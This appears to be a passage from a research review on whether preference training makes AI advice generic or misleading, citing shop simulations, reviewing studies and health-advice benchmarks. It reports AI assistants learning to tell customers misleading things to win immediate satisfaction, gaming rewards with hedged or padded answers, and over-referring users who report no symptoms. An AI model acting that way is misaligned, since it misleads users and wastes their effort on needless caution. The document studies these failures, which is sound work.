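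Training can also produce hedging because of a flaw in the reward rather than a preference for hedges. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes training models not to give in to pressure from users, using a method that compares several answers to the same question. It reports that, without a minimum length, the model learned to give very short answers, such as a single hedged sentence. These answers all earned the same low reward, so there was no difference left to learn from and training stalled.

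### Satisfaction before and after a purchase

The simulated customers in the shop rated conversations before anyone knew whether the product was suitable, so a false "yes" could satisfy them as well as a true one, and better than an honest "I don't know". *RLHS* tested how much this mattered by training the same models with feedback that the simulated customers gave after learning how the purchase had turned out.

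The average score for Llama-2-7B's customers was −0.71 after training on immediate satisfaction and 0.18 after training with hindsight. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, so an assistant that merely discouraged everyone from buying could not have reached 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B:

| Measure | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained with hindsight |
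|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked both versions about equally until they learned the outcome, so no one could have told from their first ratings which one gave better advice. This suggests that the damage came from what the training rewarded, not from preference training itself. *RLHS* doesn't report Cramér's V for the version trained with hindsight, but that version's claims almost certainly followed the facts more closely, because its customers did so much better.

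The shop experiment is therefore good evidence that preference training can weaken the link between facts and advice. It is much weaker evidence that the training of commercial assistants does so, because the models were small, the task was narrow and no human feedback was involved. The "before" models also replied like polished assistants already, so they had probably been through preference training once. If so, the comparison measures the effect of a second, poorly targeted round.

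### Other comparisons before and after training

Some developers publish their models at several stages of training, which makes it possible to compare the same model before and after each one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) did this with OLMo-2-7B, an open model. It counted how often the model failed to recall facts from its input in 400 trials:

| Stage | Failures per 400 trials |
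|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to predict text | 194 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 58 |
| After preference training with DPO | 49 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 48 |

Preference training did not make this model worse at using its input. But recalling a fact on request is easier than basing advice on it, and the shop assistants could also read their lists. In the same study, another model learned coding by reinforcement learning without preference data, and its recall accuracy fell from 59% to 51%. The researchers found no downward trend in how well they could read the correct answer from its internal activity. As in the shop, the model's answers got worse without clear evidence that it had lost the information.

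Other comparisons measure diversity, or how much a model's answers to the same question vary. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through the same training stages with different data. Diversity fell most during supervised fine-tuning when the example answers came from only two other models, and most during DPO when they came from many sources. On some tasks, nearly all of the lost diversity came from removing errors, while on others correct answers became more alike.

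It would be easy to read a loss of diversity as a loss of specificity, but the two can move in opposite directions. Mutual information between artifact and advice is

I = H(advice) − H(advice | artifact),

where H measures variety in bits. H(advice) is the variety across all artifacts, and H(advice | artifact) is the variety in repeated answers about the same one. Suppose an adviser picks one of two suggestions at random for each of two plans. H(advice) and H(advice | artifact) are then both 1 bit, so I is 0. If training makes the adviser always give the first plan one suggestion and the second plan the other, repeated answers no longer vary and I rises to 1. If training makes it give both plans the same suggestion, repeated answers also stop varying, but I stays at 0. A study that only measures how much answers to the same question vary can't tell these two outcomes apart.

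*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compared how closely models' answers resembled human answers before and after DPO. DPO reduced the resemblance in all four tests for models that had first learned to imitate human answers, but increased it in three of the four for models that had not.

None of these comparisons measures how specific advice is, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this for preference training aimed at general helpfulness. The OLMo models are publicly available from each stage of training, so researchers could ask the model from each stage for advice on the same test plans, with and without reused questions, and count how often it suggests removing such questions.

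### Training on authors' replies

Preference training can also aim at specificity. *FeedEval* trained a small evaluator to prefer the more specific of two pieces of feedback, and Mun and colleagues trained the adviser itself. They used reviews and authors' replies for about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR. GPT-4.1 split the reviews into single comments and recorded whether the authors agreed with each one and whether they promised to act on it, in a revision or in future work. A comment counted as successful if the authors both agreed and promised to act.

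The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in two steps:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate successful comments.
2. In DPO, it learned from pairs of reviews. In some pairs, the losing review contained more comments that the authors had rejected. In others, it contained successful comments that GPT-5 mini had spoiled, for example by removing every detail of the paper.

The second kind of pair reverses the first link in the chain, because here the generic version always loses. Afterwards, GPT-5 mini scored the comments 0.75 points higher on a five-point scale for how closely they referred to the paper. This score is partly circular, since the same model had written the generic examples. The 13 authors' ratings of comments on their own papers are better evidence:

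| Measure | Qwen3-8B | After both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (1–5) | 2.89 | 3.50 |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| Accepted as valid | 41.5% | 58.1% |

The gains in specificity and helpfulness are statistically significant, but the gain in validity is not. So preference training does not have to make advice generic, and even a small model can learn to give more specific advice if the rejected answers in its training data are generic.

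Part of the gain may come from making fewer comments. Qwen3-8B made about 21 comments per paper before training and fewer than six afterwards, and the authors rated five random comments from each version. If 6 of the original 21 comments were specific, a model that learned only to leave out the other 15 would look far more specific without adding any specific comments. Authors would still benefit, because they would no longer have to search for the good comments.

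The study also can't show how much the generic examples contributed, because DPO used them together with the other kinds of losing comment. Mun and colleagues had discarded any rewrite whose fault an AI judge could not name. This removed over a third of the generic rewrites, so the ones used in training were mostly easy to recognise.

The change in the comments' topics was less encouraging. Mun and colleagues trained another model to predict how authors would respond to comments. They then looked at comments that had a good predicted response but matched no point on which several human reviewers agreed. In this group, the share of comments requesting more datasets was 2.7 times as large after preference training, and the share on the implications of the research was 3.5 times as large. GPT-4 overused both topics in 2023. The share requesting ablations also doubled, while comments on novelty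 disappeared. A request for more datasets can be specific, but authors may also agree to a stock request because it is hard to dispute, and training on their agreement would then reward such requests. Mun and colleagues suspect that their prediction model accepts some generic comments too easily, so they discard comments with low quality scores before using it.

### Learning to decorate advice

A model can also get a high specificity score by adding details of the artifact to advice that doesn't depend on them. One of the shop assistants did something similar without any training for specificity. A customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, Llama-3-8B correctly replied that options A and C had one and that C was cheaper, at $302. After training, it recommended option B, at $268, as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", and added that B was corded and bagless.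 Both details were correct, but the model didn't mention that B's filter type was missing from the list. A rater who counted correct details would give the reply a good score.

Preference data may encourage such decoration. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, and that reward models learn from this to favour longer ones.

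Rewards for personalised answers have the same weakness if the reward model can't check the details. *PrLM* (2025) trains a reward model on 5,000 pairs of answers, one written with the user's profile and one without it. The reward model is given the question and the answer but not the profile, so it can learn what a personalised answer usually looks like but can't check whether the details are true of this user. An invented preference for Italian food could therefore score as high as a real one.

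*COPE* (2026) adds a safeguard by multiplying two scores:

reward = completeness × personalisation.

Completeness is 1 if the answer covers the task and 0 if it leaves out key points, so personal details can't make up for an incomplete answer. But they can still raise the reward of a complete answer without improving its advice. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) instead filters the training examples, which are rewritten prompts. It discards rewrites that add only boilerplate or don't lead to a measurably better answer. The second filter is more useful for excluding superficial personal details, provided that the judge doesn't rate answers as better just because they contain such details.

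In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues tie the reward more closely to the question by training a decoder to reconstruct from an answer what the question was asking. They use the decoder's error to guide the training of the reward model. The question should be hard to reconstruct from a stock answer, but easy if the answer restates the question before giving stock advice.

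A reward based on pairs of artifacts would be harder to game. One pair could be a test plan that reuses questions and the same plan without the reused questions. A suggestion to remove reused questions would score higher than a suggestion to add diversity for the first plan, and lower for the second. Repeating details of the plan would not give either suggestion an advantage, because both could do it.

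Mao and colleagues tried a simple version of this with length. They copied some of their training examples, added a request for the shortest or longest possible answer, and marked the originally rejected answer as the preferred one. With ordinary training, these copies lowered the reward model's average RewardBench score from 52.0 to 46.4, because the model learned to judge by length alone and largely ignored the request. Choosing training pairs by their answer-only reward brought the score back to 51.6. Training on pairs of test plans could fail in the same way if the winning suggestions shared some other feature, so researchers would still have to run an input-change test on the trained adviser, using flaws that did not appear in its training.

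## When is a generic or cautious recommendation the right one?

Training that always favors specific comments over generic ones is based on the assumption that the specific comment is better. Health advice is a good area for testing that assumption, because "see a doctor" is generic enough to suit almost anyone, yet leaving it out can do harm.

### The same fault in many cases

If most test plans lack a margin of error, an adviser is right to give most developers the same advice, which is to add one. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shared fault in treatment plans written by ten language models. The models received the records of 70 real outpatients in China, and general practitioners scored their answers. In 28 of the cases, the plan needed a treatment goal, such as a target for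 blood pressure or blood sugar, but each model omitted one in 11 to 18 of those cases.

About half of the plans have no target, so a supervisor could write "State the target" on each of those and be correct every time. The comment would do badly in a swap test because it fits so many other plans, and a score that penalises repetition would mark it down. But it would pass an input-change test if the supervisor stopped making it once a plan had a target.

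Checklists rely on repetition because people forget routine steps. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate AI and human criticisms and to comment on the AI reviewers' strengths and weaknesses. The largest group of favourable comments (45 of 132) praised checks of statistics and methods that human reviewers often skip, such as whether the authors had reported uncertainty properly.

The largest group of critical comments (54 of 260) concerned standards that were reasonable in general but too severe for the field. For example, a GPT-5.2 review included a request for everything an outsider would need to reproduce a particle-physics measurement, but research groups at the CERN laboratory normally keep that material internal. Another 37 comments concerned AI reviews that listed something as missing when it was in the paper. One Claude Opus 4.5 review included the objection that a study of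 air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper gave an equation for correcting it. The same objection may be right for many other papers, so the reviewer has to check whether it applies to each one.

### Missing referrals in real conversations

People who ask a chatbot about their health sometimes need the generic recommendation and don't get it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations, of which 15,555 were about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less. Between 21% and 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country.

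One of the researchers then checked a sample of 128 high-risk conversations for faults. In 56 of them (44%), ChatGPT went beyond what it could judge and didn't refer the user to a professional, or it played down how serious or urgent the problem was. In 61 (48%), it gave incorrect or harmful advice, and some conversations had both faults. One reply advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an exposed infant.

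The figure of 56 is weaker evidence for referrals than it looks. Gemini's instructions gave "recommending professional consultation" as an example of advice with a negligible risk of harm, and required it to mark down replies that lacked such guidance when the user clearly needed it. A missing referral therefore helped get a conversation rated high-risk. The researcher also coded only high-risk conversations, so we don't know how often the others lacked a referral. No clinician checked the ratings, and the researchers call the counts illustrative.

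However, replies without a referral were not always rated high-risk. Suggesting a spice mix for a chronic condition without mentioning a doctor was rated high-risk, but suggesting a herbal drink for a simple cough was not.

### When the adviser hardly knows the person

Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for someone with a condition the adviser doesn't know about. Fasting, for instance, poses little risk to a healthy adult but a serious risk to someone with an ulcer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Gemini rate 5,657 of the conversations again, this time with a profile of what the user had revealed about their health in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points.

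Part of this shift comes from the new instructions, which allowed Gemini to take off a point for vulnerable users. That one-point deduction can't explain the whole shift, since at least 12.5% of the conversations in each country lost three points or more.

An adviser who sees only the question therefore has a good reason to add "check with your doctor if you have a medical condition". But in the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually already told ChatGPT the relevant fact. An adviser who knows about the ulcer should tell this user not to fast and explain why. Caution is easier to justify when the adviser has no way to get the missing fact than when they could have looked it up or asked.

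### Referrals after mental health disclosures

Whether a referral is appropriate also depends on how serious the problem is. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety. They described each symptom at four levels, from absent to severe, with five wordings for each level, which made 840 prompts. The prompts about insomnia range from "I've been sleeping well" to lying awake for a long time in the middle of the night. Eight models answered all the prompts, and another model labelled whether each answer referred the user to a mental health professional, another health professional or a helpline. Its labels agreed closely with a human annotator's (κ between 0.83 and 0.90).

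The researchers based their expectations on guidelines for mental health first aid, which teach people without clinical training how to support someone in distress. The guidelines include only recommendations supported by at least 80% of practitioners and at least 80% of people with experience of the condition. They recommend professional help when symptoms last a long time or interfere with daily life. The same rule applies to everyone, but following it should produce more referrals as symptoms get worse.

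All eight models made far more referrals for mild symptoms than for none, but only some made significantly more as symptoms became severe. This is not necessarily a fault in the others, because a model that already refers most people with mild symptoms can't refer many more. The clearer problem is that every model recommended professional help to some users who had reported no symptom, including one who wrote "My energy levels have not changed much."

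Emotional symptoms led to more referrals to mental health professionals and helplines, and physical symptoms led to more referrals to doctors. Even a generic recommendation can therefore be partly specific.

Benson and colleagues do not treat a higher referral rate as better, since a referral can be unnecessary or hard to find. On average, the helpline appeared two-thirds of the way through the answer, and Gemma 3 12B wrote 885 words before the first one. Nearly all the helplines were for people in the United States, England, Canada or Australia, so they would have been little use to ChatGPT users in India or Brazil. When the researchers told the models to play a fictional character, most models made less than half as many referrals, and the drop was significant even for severe symptoms.

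### Referrals that can be followed

Even when a cautious recommendation is right, it can be too vague to follow. In the high blood pressure cases that Li and colleagues studied, most models recommended a "sodium-restricted diet" without a daily limit, such as 5 grams (presumably of salt). Adding the limit would make the advice more useful but hardly more specific to the patient, because the same limit suits most such patients.

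The scores barely reflected this fault. The vague diet advice generally met the basic scoring standard, and the models scored higher on health education than experienced physicians, although that group had only two physicians. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeleMedBench*, tested newer models as doctors in simulated online consultations and set more detailed requirements for referrals. At least two physicians reviewed the reference answer for each case. An AI judge then assessed the referral in four steps:

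1. It classifies the urgency as an emergency, an outpatient visit soon, or a visit when convenient.
2. It checks whether the department matches the reference, is another one that could handle the problem, is unsuitable, or is missing.
3. It looks for safety problems. If the patient needs to be seen in person and the AI doctor only advises going "if it doesn't get better", the judge treats the referral as not made.
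4. A fixed table combines these results into a grade of accurate, acceptable or unacceptable, and the first two pass.

The rules for follow-up are similar, and a vague reminder to keep monitoring fails if it doesn't specify what to watch.

On the 579 public cases, the models passed on referral 74% to 93% of the time, but on follow-up only 18% to 74%. A good referral often doesn't require the right diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna passed on diagnosis in 39% of cases and on referral in 81%, presumably because it can be clear that a patient needs a doctor before anyone knows what is wrong. This is a good argument for cautious advice from an adviser with limited information. The best model passed only 23.4% of consultations overall, because passing also required getting every other clinical decision right, communicating well and keeping proper records.

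Some of the scoring rules are lenient towards vague advice. If the urgency of a referral can't be inferred, the judge records it as "soon". Zhu and colleagues also grade answers to patients' questions. Boilerplate such as "drink more water" counts as "perfunctory" but still passes, because a consultation fails on this measure only if the AI doctor ignores a question completely. Evaluators could test how much the referral score depends on the patient by scoring a script that sends everyone to the same clinic within a few days.

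### When is specific advice worth the risk?

Whether to give specific advice depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that generic advice is worth 1 point to the reader, and that specific advice is worth 5 points if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. If it is right with probability p, its average value is

5p − 10(1 − p) = 15p − 10.

Specific advice has an average benefit of 15p − 10, where p is the chance that the adviser is right. This is more than the generic advice's benefit of 1 only if p is above 11 ÷ 15, or about 73%. Specific advice from an adviser who is right 60% of the time would do harm on average (15 × 0.6 − 10 = −1), so the generic advice would be better.

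For other values, the break-even probability is

(value of generic advice + harm of a mistake) ÷ (value if right + harm of a mistake).

| Situation | Generic | Specific and right | Specific and wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 5 | −10 | 73% |
| The reader already knows the generic advice | 0 | 5 | −10 | 67% |
| The mistake is easy to undo | 1 | 5 | −1 | 33% |
| The mistake is very dangerous | 1 | 5 | −100 | 96% |
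| A warning limits the harm of a mistake | 1 | 5 | −4 | 56% |

The last row gives a reason to combine the two kinds of advice. A specific suggestion about exercise is less risky if it comes with a list of symptoms that mean the user should stop and see a doctor.

An adviser can also vary its approach from case to case. Suppose that it would be right 90% of the time in 60 of 100 cases and 50% of the time in the other 40, and knows which are which. Specific advice is then worth 3.5 points on average in the clear cases and −2.5 in the unclear ones:

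| Policy | Total for 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Always generic | 100 |
| Always specific | 60 × 3.5 − 40 × 2.5 = 110 |
| Specific in the clear cases, generic in the others | 60 × 3.5 + 40 × 1 = 250 |

A specificity score alone would favour the second policy, while a plain error count would favour the first. Asking a question might be better still. If we deducted half a point for the reader's effort and the question raised the adviser's accuracy in the unclear cases to 90%, each of those cases would be worth 3 points instead of 1.

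*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing a confidence threshold into test questions. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% confident. According to the paper, the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training models to follow whatever threshold the prompt sets, which an earlier method failed to do.

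A model can often choose among several levels of detail. In Goren and colleagues' method, it writes increasingly general versions of a doubtful claim, rates its confidence in each, and keeps the most specific one above the threshold. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to choose the level directly, for questions about single facts. The training target depends on how far a model's repeated answers agree. If they gave different days but the same year, for example, the model would learn to give only the year. Because a model can repeat the same mistake, the researchers check correctness separately against outside references.

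### Scoring truth and information together

An evaluator who wants to reward justified caution without rewarding empty answers needs more than one score. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "No comment" every time. The paper therefore scores informativeness separately.

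The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) distinguish truthful answers from informative ones. For example, "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative, while "7 years of bad luck" is informative but not truthful as an answer to what happens when you smash a mirror.

The table shows the results for the most truthful model, a version of GPT-3, and for one person who answered 250 of the questions:

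| | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Human | 87% | 7% | 6% |

Lin and colleagues found that most of GPT-3's true answers contained no useful information. Changing the prompt affected how often its answers were true but had little effect on how often they were both true and informative. The researchers would have missed this if they had scored only truthfulness.

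Their two scores still wouldn't identify most generic advice, because an answer counts as informative if it is potentially relevant to the question. "See a doctor" is a true and relevant answer to a question about chest pain, and to many other questions.

### Correct, significant and well supported

In the study by Kim and colleagues, the 45 scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it had at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, had the highest significance and came with enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper:

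| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The best human reviewers made the fewest mistakes, but the correct criticisms from all three AI reviewers were more important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the best human, while the other two scored about the same as that human. A common criticism, such as that a check of the statistics is missing, can get full marks under this scoring if it is correct and important for the paper being reviewed.

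The length limits may have helped the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms per paper and made 4.2 on average, whereas human reviews contained 8.8. A human who also listed small corrections would have lowered their own average for significance. Scientists agreed least about significance. Two scientists rating the same criticism gave it the same significance in 59.9% of cases, compared with 85.8% for correctness.

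The combined measure scores both wrong and trivial criticisms as zero. If a fully positive criticism instead earns 5 points, a wrong one −10, and any other 1, the best human averages 2.08 points per criticism and GPT-5.2 averages 1.88, which reverses their order. GPT-5.2 ranks higher only if the penalty for a wrong criticism is less than about 6.7 points. A penalty that low is probably more realistic for peer review, because authors know their paper and can reject a mistaken criticism. A patient who gets wrong advice about a drug is much less likely to notice the mistake.
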